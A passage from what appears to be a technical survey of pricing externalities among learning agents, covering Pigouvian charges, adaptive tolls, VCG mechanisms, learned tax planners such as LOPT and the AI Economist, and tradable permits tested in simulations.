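The theorem assumes that each agent is too small to affect the price, which isn't true of the reservoir's two agents. If each pays X/2 per unit and takes into account that discharging more raises the price on all its units, agent 1 stops at about 4.5 units and agent 2 at about 1.9. They pollute too little, and welfare is 34.3 instead of 36. The planner can correct this by charging each agent for the total harm it adds, holding the other's discharge fixed, instead of charging a common price per unit.

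In *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, Sandholm (2005) considers a finite number of agents, each of which pays for the current effect of its action on the others, compared with staying out. He also drops the concavity condition, so the agents may face several equilibria, some of them bad. They can leave the bad ones because an agent usually picks its best action but sometimes picks a worse one, with probabilities proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η measures the amount of noise. As η approaches zero, the long-run share of time the group spends at an optimum approaches 100 per cent.

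The long run can be very long. When both agents are poisoning the well, each would lose 5 by stopping alone. With η = 1, an agent reconsidering its choice stops anyway about once in 150 tries, after which the other agent gains by stopping too. With η = 0.5, this happens about once in 22,000 tries. Less noise makes the good outcome more stable once the agents reach it, but they take longer to reach it.

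### Moving the charge step by step

Sandholm's price reacts instantly, but real charges usually change less often than behaviour does. Calculating the right charge in advance is no easy alternative, since, as *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022) points out, the equilibrium that learning agents will reach is typically hard to compute in large systems. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, therefore let the planner revise the charges while the agents are still learning. Agents and planner follow two rules:

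xₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)·xₖ + γₖ·f(xₖ, pₖ)

pₖ₊₁ = (1 − βₖ)·pₖ + βₖ·e(xₖ).

At step k, xₖ lists the agents' actions and pₖ their charges per unit. The function f is whatever learning method the agents use, such as moving towards a best response, and γₖ is their step size. The planner moves each charge a fraction βₖ of the way towards the measured externality e, which is the marginal cost of the agent's action to society minus its marginal cost to the agent. In the reservoir, e is X/2 because the agents' private benefits cancel in the subtraction.

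If the process comes to rest, each charge equals the externality at the agents' equilibrium, so that equilibrium is also the social optimum. Whether it comes to rest is a separate matter. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that it does under these conditions:

- For any fixed charges, the agents have exactly one equilibrium, it doesn't jump when the charges change slightly, and their learning method reaches it from any starting point.
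- The social cost is smooth and strictly convex, so it has a single minimum.
- The planner's steps become negligible next to the agents' steps (βₖ/γₖ goes to zero). Both kinds of step shrink, but slowly enough that their sums are infinite while the sums of their squares are finite. For example, γₖ = k^−0.6 and βₖ = k^−0.9 will do.
- Actions and charges stay bounded, and the equation dp/dt = e(x*(p)) − p settles at the optimal charge, where x*(p) is the agents' equilibrium under charges p.

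The whole process settles from every starting point if the equation in the last condition does. If the equation settles only from starting points near its resting point, the planner has to begin with a fairly good guess and take small steps. The paper shows that the process settles from every starting point for a family of games with quadratic costs, but only from nearby ones for road tolls.

The reservoir shows why the planner should move slowly. Suppose the agents settle fully after each change and the planner then moves the charge a quarter of the way towards the measured marginal damage. Starting from 0, the charge rises to 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on towards 4. If the planner instead moves the charge the whole way each time, it first jumps to 8, which is far too high, then drops to 1, and eventually alternates between 2 and 6 forever.

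Charges could instead be set by trial and error, making small changes and keeping those that lower the total cost. Maheshwari and colleagues show how this can get stuck. One unit of traffic chooses between two identical roads, and the delay on each equals its share of the traffic. An even split is best, with a total delay of 1/2. If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, everybody takes the cheaper road and the total delay is 1. A slightly different toll still leaves everybody there, so the trial method finds no improvement and stops. The externality rule raises the toll on the full road towards 1 and lowers the toll on the empty road towards 0, and it keeps adjusting them until both tolls are 1/2.

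I'd expect the condition on learning to be the weak point with capable agents.

The proof allows almost any learning method but assumes that agents respond only to the current charge. A patient agent that learns how the planner revises charges can discharge less now to pay less later. If both reservoir agents do this, they face the same incentive as under the price of X/2 that they could influence, and they again discharge too little.

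### Tolls that make the worst case worse

Both approaches need the good equilibrium to be the only one, or enough noise to escape the bad ones. Road traffic with a limited number of drivers may not meet this condition. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which each driver picks a route and the delay on each road depends on how many drivers use it. The paper measures a toll by its price of anarchy, which is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, on the network where this ratio is highest. A value of 1 means that selfish drivers always reach the optimum.

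A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay they add to others. It achieves a price of anarchy of 1 when there are infinitely many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, but with a finite number of drivers the price of anarchy is higher than with no toll.

| How delay grows with traffic | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best local toll | Best fixed local toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
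| Linearly | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.012 | 2.15 |
| Up to the square | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.101 | 5.33 |
| Up to the cube | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.551 | 18.36 |

Paccagnan and colleagues give an example with two drivers, where the worst equilibrium has a total delay of 2 without tolls and 6 with them. The following network produces those totals. Every road has a delay equal to the number of cars on it. Each driver can take a direct road of their own, or a detour over three roads, one of which is the other driver's direct road. If both go direct, each has a delay of 1. If both take the detour, each has all three roads to themselves and a delay of 3. Without tolls, a driver on the detour would switch to the direct road, share it with the other driver and have a delay of 2. The marginal-cost toll adds 1 for the delay this causes the other driver, who is on that road only because they are taking the detour too.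 The delay and toll then add up to 3, the same as the delay on the detour, so neither driver gains by switching.

The drivers are stuck in much the same way as the two poisoners, since neither has a reason to move until the other does. The optimum is still an equilibrium under marginal-cost tolls, and the table covers only the worst networks. On a fixed network, these tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows, so the result is more of a concern for small groups of agents with a few distinct options than for cities.

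Better tolls don't require much more information. Each "local" toll in the table depends only on its road's delay function and, except in the last column, the road's current traffic. For example, if a road's delay is α times the square of its traffic, the best fixed toll is 3α. Earlier tolls designed with knowledge of the whole network achieve 2 in the linear case, barely better than the 2.012 that local tolls achieve. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) lets tolls use any information, and also finds that local tolls come very close to the best possible.

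### Asking the agents what they want

The planner can also ask the agents for the missing information. Ng and colleagues propose a protocol in which, at every step, each agent reports a number for how much each possible joint action is worth to it. The mechanism picks the joint action with the highest total, the environment returns rewards, and each agent pays the pivot payment for the loss its participation causes the others. When an environment's next state depends only on the current state and actions, such schemes are called Markov VCG mechanisms, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

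In the protocol, an agent's true valuation of an action is the reward it expects from then on minus the payments it expects to make in later steps. If the other agents report truthfully, the last step is an ordinary pivot payment, so agent i does best by reporting truthfully there, for the same reason as in the reservoir example. By backward induction, the same holds at every earlier step. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than the usual one for a one-off auction, where truthful reporting is best whatever the others do.

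The agents also have to agree on what a valuation means. In an example from Ng and colleagues, two agents stand at a tunnel that only one can enter, with a treasure at the end worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If both report the value of the treasure, the first agent enters and pays 90. If the first agent instead subtracts that expected payment and reports 10, while the second still reports 90, the mechanism sends in the second agent, which values the treasure less, and charges it 10. The formal definition avoids this by specifying what every agent should count, but it assumes that the agents know the environment fully, so learning agents can only approximate it.

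The planner must then make the agents do what the mechanism picked, which Sandholm calls the problem of obedience. A highway planner using such a mechanism would have to collect reports from all drivers, compute the best assignment, announce it and punish anyone who took a different road, because a driver assigned a longer route has an incentive to take a shorter one. A toll leaves the choice of road to the driver. A reporting mechanism looks attractive on a platform that carries out every action itself, since obedience there needs no enforcement. Elsewhere, the planner has to observe individual behaviour closely enough to punish disobedience, which is more than a toll requires.

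Payments also need a currency the agents care about. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no currency, for settings such as a university cluster shared by several labs. Each lab reports how many high-value jobs it has waiting, and the scheduler picks at random among the labs that have any. For each pair of labs, the scheduler tracks how much one lab's reports have reduced the service the other can expect. A lab whose debt grows too large must temporarily report zero jobs.

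The scheduler estimates the harm from a report by simulating the future twice with the same random events, once with the actual report and once with a typical honest one, and stops when the two simulations agree. A lab that follows a simple honest strategy gets close to the best share of its ideal service that any scheduler could guarantee. That share can be as low as about 63 per cent if unserved jobs expire at once, and it approaches 100 per cent when jobs can wait. The guarantee doesn't depend on the other labs learning sensibly or reporting honestly, and it holds even if they all conspire against the lab, but it doesn't ensure the highest total welfare.

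### A fine taken as permission

All of this assumes that a charge makes a harmful action less attractive. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, found a case where it didn't. They followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks and counted the parents who collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose to roughly twice its earlier level and stayed there even after they dropped the fine in week 17. There was no such change at the four centres without a fine.

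The best-known explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. This gives little reason to expect the same reaction from a program trained only on rewards, because it has no guilt. But the program's owner might react like the parents, and so might a language model that has picked up human norms from text.

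Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre would do to someone who was often late. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was small, and they still knew this after the centre removed it. Any agent that is unsure how severely the planner will react could learn the same thing from a low charge. The study covers ten centres in one city and a small fine, so it is weak evidence against penalties that match the full harm. If the fine had matched the full harm of waiting, any remaining lateness would have been worth it by Pigou's argument. The study is better evidence against a token charge, which can displace a stronger restraint.

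### Harm that nobody can undo

Some people object to pricing certain harms at all. A price lets anyone who can pay go ahead, and if the harm is permanent, no later payment restores what was lost. In Harvest, the right charge for picking the last apple in a patch would equal everything the patch would still have yielded to the other agents. A planner who sets the charge too low can't correct this after the patch is gone.

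A defender of pricing can answer that a ban is just a very high price. If even the lowest credible estimate of the harm exceeds the most any agent could gain, a penalty equal to the harm would deter everyone. The planner then loses nothing by forbidding the action and doesn't need an exact estimate of the harm. Where some agents might gain more than the harm, a ban could block actions worth allowing, and the planner has to weigh that loss against the risk of having misjudged the harm.

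The answer works less well for agents that are still learning, because they learn partly by trying things, and a charge deters them only after they have learned about it. Suppose the reservoir's fish die out for good if total discharge ever exceeds 12. If a planner starts with no charge and raises it step by step, total discharge begins at 16 and the fish die out before the first adjustment. If the planner instead starts with a charge of 8 and lowers it by quarter steps, the total rises towards 8 from below, so settled agents never exceed 12. An agent experimenting at random could still push the total past 12. In a simulation, the designer can prevent that by removing the dangerous action from the agent's options and charging for the rest.

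## Learned taxes and imposed penalties in simulated environments

Mistakes in a simulation also do little harm, so a planner can run the same commons thousands of times, try different charges and keep those that raise welfare, without a formula for the right charge. In most of the experiments below, the planner is a program that learns alongside the agents. Better agents would not remove the need for a planner. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that when independent learners do worse than a central planner could, the system is working as specified, and closing the gap requires a toll rather than a better learning algorithm.

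### A planner that learns the tax

LOPT, the method that Hua and colleagues built on their definition of an externality, is the most direct attempt to learn a Pigouvian penalty. It adds a tax planner to the game, and each step works as follows:

1. The planner observes the state of the whole environment, every agent's action and every agent's reward.
2. It sets a tax rate θᵢ between 0 and 1 for each agent, and an allowance rate δᵢ, which is the agent's share of the money collected. The shares add up to 1.
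3. Each agent learns from its reward after tax and allowance, rᵢ − θᵢ·rᵢ + δᵢ·(θ₁r₁ + … + θₙrₙ).
4. The planner learns from the sum of the agents' original rewards, so it moves towards rates that lead to high totals.

The planner can also save tax revenue in a "bank" and pay it out later. This helps in Cleanup, where an episode starts with no apples and therefore no income to tax. To keep the planner from hoarding money or paying out more than it collects, Hua and colleagues penalise it for any difference between total taxes and total allowances over an episode.

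A percentage of reward is an unusual form for a Pigouvian penalty. In the reservoir, a constant rate would not change an agent's choice, because an agent that keeps 60 per cent of every benefit still does best at 10 units. The rate therefore has to depend on the action. If the planner takes nothing from agent 1 at 6 units and a quarter of its benefit at 10 units, agent 1 keeps 42 at 6 units and 37.5 at 10, so it prefers 6.

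The first test was Escape Room, a game from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020). An agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if enough other agents pull a lever. It receives a reward of −1 for pulling the lever or walking to a closed door. One agent has to pull the lever in the two-agent version and two in the three-agent version, so the best possible totals are 10 − 1 = 9 and 10 − 2 = 8. Hua and colleagues' text reverses these two values, but Yang and colleagues give them correctly.

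LOPT quickly reached the best total in both versions, and its agents finished in a single step. The planner taxed the agent that left and paid those at the lever. With two agents, for example, moving 3 from the agent that left to the one at the lever leaves them with 7 and 2, so both do better than if they had stayed put. Standard learners without a planner failed completely. LIO, Yang and colleagues' own method, came close to the best total but fluctuated more. Some of that difference probably comes from the training settings. LOPT's learning rate was ten times LIO's, and in the three-agent version LIO's agents were acting at random 30 per cent of the time at the end of training, compared with 5 per cent for LOPT's.

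Hua and colleagues then tried Cleanup with two agents, on a 7-by-7 map and a harder 10-by-10 map. LOPT came close to the best possible total on both. Most of the other methods also did so on the smaller map, including standard learners with no planner, so that map hardly tests whether a tax is needed. The methods differed more on the larger map, where agents that could give one another rewards through an extra action did poorly, as did Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, which dislike earning much more or less than others.

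The hardest test had five agents on a map of 18 by 25 squares, where apples grew back at a tenth of the small map's rate. Hua and colleagues report that LOPT outperformed a standard learner and two methods that give agents extra rewards for influence or curiosity. In one episode they describe in detail, two agents harvested all the time and paid heavy taxes, while a third only cleaned and received large allowances. The other two did some of each, and the planner paid them for cleaning and taxed them for harvesting. The planner produced this pattern, which a Pigouvian scheme should produce, without being given information about which activity was harmful.

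The experiments did not compare the learned tax with a simple fixed tax, such as a levy on every apple with the proceeds going to whoever cleaned. They therefore don't show how much of the gain required a learned tax.

Hua and colleagues also prove two theorems, but these guarantee little. The first says that some set of rates reproduces the optimal Pigouvian tax if one treats the other agents' actions as a fixed part of the environment. The proof shows only that any charge can be written as a percentage of a nonzero reward, and the planner may be unable to set that percentage. To charge an agent 60 for poisoning the well when it gains 5 from doing so, the planner would need a rate of 1,200 per cent, but its network can't set a rate above 100 per cent.

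The second theorem also ignores the agents' influence on one another. According to the theorem, if the planner's rates maximise total reward, they are "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal tax, which in the proof means that they make each agent prefer the right action. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such rates, or support Hua and colleagues' claim that the method quantifies externalities. A fine of 6 and a fine of 60 both stop the poisoner, so a planner that maximises only total reward gains nothing by choosing the one that matches the harm.

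### Earlier learned incentives

LOPT followed several years of work on programs that learn how to influence other learners. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a planner to add bonuses and fines of up to 3 points to the payoffs of simple two-player games. Because these payments come after a player has acted, they can affect only what the player learns to do next. The planner therefore predicts each player's next learning step and chooses payments that push this step towards a higher total payoff.

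After 4,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, the probability that both players cooperated was 98.7 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent without the planner. The payments shrank towards zero because the planner switched from rewarding cooperation to fining defection, which had become rare. But the players still needed the threat of a fine to keep cooperating. When the researchers turned the planner off for another 4,000 rounds, the probability of mutual cooperation fell to 0.48 per cent. Cooperation continued without the planner only in Stag Hunt, a game where a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too.

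These results also depended on the planner being able to calculate exactly how the players' strategies affected the payoffs. When it had to estimate this from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma reached only 61.3 per cent, even though the planner paid out more than four times as much per round.

In LIO, agents learn to pay one another without a planner. They play an episode, and the recipients learn from their rewards and payments. After a second episode, each payer adjusts its payments based on its reward in that episode minus what it had paid. In two-agent Cleanup, one agent became the cleaner while the other harvested and paid it, and their combined reward came close to that of agents trained centrally on their joint reward. But an agent pays only for what benefits itself. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma, the LIO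 agent paid its partner to cooperate while defecting itself. For the same reason, neither discharger in the reservoir would pay the other to protect the water users.

*The AI Economist* (2021) moved from small games to a simulated economy in which agents gather materials, build houses and trade while a learned planner sets income tax brackets. These taxes redistribute income rather than price a harm, but they can be compared with Emmanuel Saez's formula for the optimal income tax. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned tax matched the formula in a one-step economy, where the formula is exact. In a richer economy with four agents, the learned tax beat one based on the formula by 8 per cent on total utility and 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. The survey cautions that this ranking depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on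 agents responding only through the actions in the model.

Even within the model, highly skilled agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income over time. The choice of measure also matters in practice. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) compared several planners in the same kind of economy, with agents that kept learning while taxes changed every 100 steps. In pursuing equality, one planner reduced productivity so much that it scored lower on the product of the two.

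*AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) applies learned prices to a shared fishery. Eight boats fish four stocks and sell their catch in a market. The planner observes the stocks, the boats' fishing effort, and the buyers' budgets and preferences, and sets the price of each kind of fish. The benchmark is the set of market equilibrium prices, at which supply equals demand. These prices do not include the loss that today's catch causes next season. The table gives the results when fish are scarce.

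| | Market prices | Planner with four equal goals | Planner with fish stocks as its only goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall from the unfished stock level | 97.3% | 82.1% | 63.3% |
| Episodes in which a stock ran out | 9.79% | 4.59% | 2.24% |

The four goals are the boats' income, the buyers' benefit, fairness and the fish stocks. When fish were more plentiful, the planner with all four goals reduced the shortfall from about 34 to 28.7 per cent. Boats and buyers each lost about 7 per cent in welfare, and about 15 per cent of the catch went unsold. The boats lost 31 per cent under the planner whose only goal was fish stocks.

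The learned prices differed from the market's by 170 to 437 per cent on average, which would make them hard for any government to impose. Danassis and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from market prices, which reduced the difference to between 17 and 20 per cent. They present such "nudges" as the more realistic route to adoption. In their detailed results, however, the shortfall in fish returned to 33.6 per cent, which eliminated nearly all of the environmental gain, although they write that the change had no significant effect on the original goals.

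### A charge that changed nothing

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) imposed a charge at several levels rather than learning one. In their simulator, SWARM, pairs of agents make deals. A formula estimates the probability p that a deal is beneficial from observable signs, such as progress on the task and the amount of rework. The expected harm to others is 2·(1 − p), and each party to the deal pays a share of it. "Toxicity" is the average of 1 − p over all accepted deals.

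| Share of the harm charged to each party | Reported welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262.1 | 0.315 |
| 0.1 | 229.2 | 0.315 |
| 0.3 | 163.2 | 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 97.3 | 0.315 |
| 0.7 | 31.4 | 0.315 |
| 1 | −67.5 | 0.315 |

Welfare falls linearly, by about 33 for every extra tenth of the harm, as would be expected if the agents made the same deals at every level and only the bill changed. The agents follow scripts and can't adapt to what they pay. If the reservoir's agents couldn't adapt either, a charge of 4 per unit would take 64 from their owners and leave the water as dirty as before, because a charge reduces harm only by changing what agents do.

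The fall to −67.5 comes from how Aiersilan and Savitt measure welfare. They count the agents' payoffs after charges, which leaves out the money collected and any harm the agents haven't paid for. Both parties pay, so at a share of 1 they pay for the harm twice. The charges then total about 330, which puts the harm at about 165. Counting the harm once and treating the charges as a transfer gives social welfare of about 97 in every row, so the charge neither raised nor lowered it.

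The results for the other instruments in SWARM fit this explanation. Auditing half of all deals instead of none left toxicity at about 0.30. A 30 per cent tax on every transaction cut welfare from 136 to 72, while toxicity rose slightly from 0.294 to 0.313. The tax applies to both harmless and harmful deals, so it would be a poor incentive to avoid harm even for agents that could learn.

Freezing agents whose toxicity exceeds a threshold can work without any learning because it removes them from the market. Tightening the threshold from its loosest setting to 0.35 lowered toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300, but also lowered welfare from 147 to 109. At 0.20, welfare fell to 38 and toxicity rose to 0.335, possibly because the rule also froze useful agents.

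Aiersilan and Savitt also conclude that strict governance reduced welfare by 40 per cent without making the system safer. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two scenarios they compare differ in more than their rules. The strictly governed one had an extra opportunistic agent, an adversarial agent and different payoffs. Toxicity stayed level despite the added agents, so the strict rules may have kept it from rising.

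They argue that the charge would work better if agents could adapt. In a companion experiment, which they report only in summary, they combined the full charge with a deal-acceptance threshold that adjusts over time. Toxicity was 34 per cent lower than with a fixed threshold, and welfare was 137 per cent higher. They also report that welfare recovered when agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection. These results support the general point that behaviour has to change. But the agents were responding to rejection, so the experiment doesn't show that the charge itself would have changed their behaviour.

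### A learned planner for people

People don't always adapt as a simulated learner would. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested a learned planner on groups of four people who shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner divided some or all of the pool among the players, who each decided how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, and the pool couldn't exceed 200. The planner influenced the players only through what it gave them, and didn't tax anyone.

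Koster and colleagues first recorded several hundred games and trained "virtual players" to imitate the people in them. They then trained the planner on the virtual players, with the players' total earnings as its reward, and tested it on new people. The first experiment compared the planner with three fixed rules, with 40 groups for each. The rules were equal shares, shares proportional to what each player had just returned, and an even mixture of the two. Under equal shares, players could rely on the others' contributions, and the pool usually collapsed. Under proportional shares, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on, and no game ended with all four players still taking part. Players earned about 150 per cent more under the learned planner than under proportional shares, the best of the three fixed rules, and their earnings were less unequal.

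The planner was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. It usually cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a larger offer. Koster and colleagues turned this into a simple rule. The planner divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to past returns, with

w = (pool / 200)²².

When the pool is full, every player gets the same amount. At 180 units, w is about 0.1, so nine tenths of the money depends on what each player returned. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned planner, and their earnings were more equal.

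Koster and colleagues then trained a new planner on data that included the earlier successes and tested it on 80 groups. Groups earned somewhat more under the planner than under the simple rule, but the earnings were distributed less equally. Players clearly preferred the rule, found it fairer and easier to understand, and would rather play under it again. The researchers had explained the rule to them, which may have helped, but nobody could explain the planner's neural network in the same way. In this case, learning was most useful for discovering a rule that people could then apply without the network.

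### Planners that see everything

LOPT's planner sees the whole environment and every action, and it can tax each reward before the agent learns from it. For the reservoir, the planner would need to see both owners' profits, which it usually can't. A planner with this much information and a resettable simulator could also replay each episode without one agent's action and charge that agent for the measured harm. Learned taxes would be most valuable where such replays are impossible, but there the planner would probably also lack the information that LOPT uses.

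Danassis and colleagues partly tested this problem by adding random errors of up to 10 per cent to the boats' effort and the buyers' stated preferences. The planner still protected the fish better than market prices did, and boats and buyers lost only a few per cent more. But random errors tend to average out, while a boat that hides part of its catch always errs in its own favour. None of the boats in the simulation could hide their catch.

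The agents also had no way to refuse a tax or leave for a game without one. The tax avoidance in *The AI Economist* suggests that learners will exploit any freedom the rules allow, and a real owner has many more options than a simulated house-builder. LOPT's planner also counts only the agents' own rewards, so in the reservoir example it would ignore the water users and find no harm to correct.

Finally, these planners learn from failures that do no real harm. The fishery planner trained for 2,400 episodes, and even the version designed only to protect the fish let a stock run out in 2.24 per cent of the episodes with scarce fish. The next episode began with the stock restored. A planner for a real fishery would have to learn in simulation first, and the quality of its prices would depend on how closely the simulated boats behaved like real ones. Koster and colleagues got their virtual players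 to match people closely, but they had hundreds of recorded games to copy, and their game takes only a few minutes to learn.

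## Quotas and tradable permits

A planner that sets a cap, a fixed limit on the total, doesn't have to search for a price. If the reservoir's planner sets a cap of 8 and can physically stop any further discharge, the total never passes 8, even while the agents are still experimenting. In a simulation, the designer only has to remove the discharge action from any agent that has used up its allowance.

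The planner limits the total and separately decides how to divide it into quotas, which the agents can't sell, or permits, which they can. The 8 units cause damage of 16 however the planner divides them, but the agents' benefits depend on the division.

| Division of a cap of 8 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents' benefit | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 4 | 4 | 48 | 32 |
| Half of what each discharged before | 5 | 3 | 51 | 35 |
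| Permits, after trading | 6 | 2 | 52 | 36 |

With 4 units each, one more unit is worth about 6 to agent 1, while agent 2 values its last unit at only about 2. If they may trade, agent 1 can buy 2 permits at a price of 4 each. Agent 1 pays 8 for an extra benefit of 10, while agent 2 gives up a benefit of 6 and receives 8. Each gains 2, and they stop trading there because another unit is now worth 4 to each.

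The planner can let agents divide the cap by trading permits, without knowing anyone's benefits. It only has to track each agent's discharges and permits. To choose the cap, though, it needs to know both the benefits and the damage. A cap of 4 or 12 gives welfare of 28 even with perfect trading, which is worse than equal quotas under the right cap. A planner who is unsure of the benefits may therefore prefer to set a price, depending on whether a wrong price or a wrong cap would reduce welfare more.

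### Why trading finds the cheapest division

Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, gave the standard proof that competitive trading meets a cap with the smallest total loss of private benefit to the agents. Each agent buys permits as long as one more is worth more to it than the price, and sells when a permit is worth less. Since all agents face the same price, one more permit ends up worth the same to every agent that still discharges, and no reallocation of permits could raise their total benefit.

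Montgomery was responding to a pessimistic result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had shown that markets could in principle handle externalities if each combination of polluter, victim and type of harm became a separate good. But each good would have only one buyer and one seller, so no competition would set its price. Permits under a common cap instead put all the polluters into one market.

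Who gets the permits at first also doesn't affect the final discharges, as Tietenberg (2003) explains in *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons*. If the planner gives all 8 to agent 1, agent 1 sells 2 of them at a price of 4, and the discharges are again 6 and 2. If the planner auctions them at that price, the agents pay 24 and 8, as under the Pigouvian penalty. The planner can therefore use the initial shares to make the scheme fairer or to win the owners' support.

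The argument depends on several premises:

- No trader is large enough to influence the price, and traders don't coordinate.
- Trading costs little, and the agents know what a permit is worth to them.
- The planner can observe each agent's discharge and enforce the limit. A hidden unit saves an agent the price of a permit, so a cap needs the same monitoring as a penalty.
- A unit does the same harm whoever discharges it, or the planner issues separate permits for different harms.

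The reservoir, with two traders, already fails the first of these.

### Bargaining over the harm itself

Coase argued that the parties can remove the externality themselves, without a cap, if rights are clear and bargaining is free. If the reservoir's owners may discharge as much as they like, the water users can pay them somewhere between 16 and 48 to cut back to 6 and 2. If the users instead have a right to clean water, the owners would gain 52 from discharging 6 and 2 and the users would lose 16, so the owners can buy permission. The rights determine who pays whom, but the discharge is the same either way, because any other level would leave a gain that the parties could still share.

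*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) drops the textbook assumption that everyone knows their own payoffs and everyone else's. In its model, an upstream player and a downstream player each repeatedly choose one of K actions. The upstream player's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's depends on both. The rewards are noisy, and neither player knows their averages, so each must learn from experience alone. The paper measures success by regret, the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice.

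Without payments, any upstream player that learns well settles on the action that is best for itself. If that action isn't best for both players together, their joint loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the downstream player does.

Scheid and colleagues then let the downstream player offer money for a particular action. It must pay at least the difference between the upstream player's best average reward and its average reward from the requested action. For agent 1 to cut its discharge from 10 to 6, for example, this minimum is 50 − 42 = 8. The downstream player doesn't know the minimum, so it has to search. It might offer 10 for many rounds and find that agent 1 usually accepts, then offer 5 and find that it usually refuses, then try 7.5, and so on towards 8. After doing this for every action, it adds a small margin to each price and uses an ordinary learning algorithm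 to find which action is worth buying.

When both players use a standard algorithm called UCB, their joint regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^¾. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, as Coase would predict, but halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. In a simulation with ten production levels, the upstream firm's own best level was 5 and the social optimum was 8. Payments moved the firm to the optimum in a run of five million rounds.

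The proof assumes that the upstream player's regret stays below a known bound whenever the offers hold steady. This rules out bluffing, because an owner that turned down 10 for a while, hoping to be offered 20, would build up too much regret. But a patient owner might bluff this way. The proof also assumes that there are only two players and that the downstream player sees which action the other took. Scheid and colleagues leave larger groups for future work. With thousands of water users, each would also rather let the others pay. Bargaining can fail even in small groups. Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Danish waterworks and farmers in which bargaining over pollution fell short of Coase's prediction, partly because the two sides had different information.

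### Two refineries at an auction

Ng and colleagues tested permits with learning agents in a simulation of two oil refineries. Each can make up to 100 million litres of fuel a day and earns 20 cents a litre before any charge. If refinery 1 makes y million litres, it emits

y³/5 − 12y² + 200y + 888

units of greenhouse gas, and refinery 2 emits twice as much for the same output. The harm is $190 per unit.

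| | Fuel, million litres a day | Emissions a day | Profit before charges, minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 200 | 302,664 | −$17.5 million |
| Price of $190 | 113 | 28,682 | $17.4 million |
| Cap of 15,000 | 97 | 15,000 | $16.6 million |

(The formula actually gives about 28,040 units at the $190 price, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.) If $190 is the right value for the harm, a cap of 15,000 is somewhat too strict, but any sensible limit would achieve nearly all of the improvement.

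To apply the cap, the planner auctions 15,000 permits a day in five tranches of 3,000. The higher bidder wins each tranche and pays the other's bid. Ng and colleagues began with simple bidders, which always offer the full profit they could make from the next tranche. Refinery 1 bids $8.4 million for the first tranche and refinery 2 bids $6.1 million, so refinery 1 wins and pays $6.1 million. After all five tranches, refinery 1 has 9,000 permits and refinery 2 has 6,000, and they have paid $11.2 million in total, or about $747 a permit.

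The researchers then replaced these bidders with Q-learners, which estimate the value of each possible bid by trial and error. The learners could see how many permits each refinery had won, but couldn't communicate.

| Bidders | Average price of a permit | Planner's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Simple bidders | $747 | $11.2 million |
| Q-learners rewarded for their own profit | about $100 | about $1.5 million |
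| Q-learners rewarded for joint profit | $0 | $0 |
| Q-learners rewarded for beating each other | about $550 | about $8 million |

The jointly rewarded learners both bid zero for the first tranche and let a coin toss decide it. The winner then bid zero again so that the other would get the second. Giving two bidders the same reward makes them behave like a single owner, so this run doesn't show that rivals will form a cartel. The result for learners rewarded for their own profit is more worrying, because they made about $9 million each, compared with $3.1 million and $5.3 million for the simple bidders.

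The cap holds at any price, because the planner still issues only 15,000 permits. With joint rewards, the refineries divided the permits as the simple bidders had, so fuel output and emissions were the same. But the planner lost $11.2 million a day that it could have used to compensate victims or reduce other taxes. It also lost information about what permits were worth. By the refineries' own emission formulas, one more permit would have been worth about $280 to refinery 1 and $390 to refinery 2, but from a price of zero the planner could wrongly conclude that nobody wanted another permit and that it could tighten the cap at no cost.

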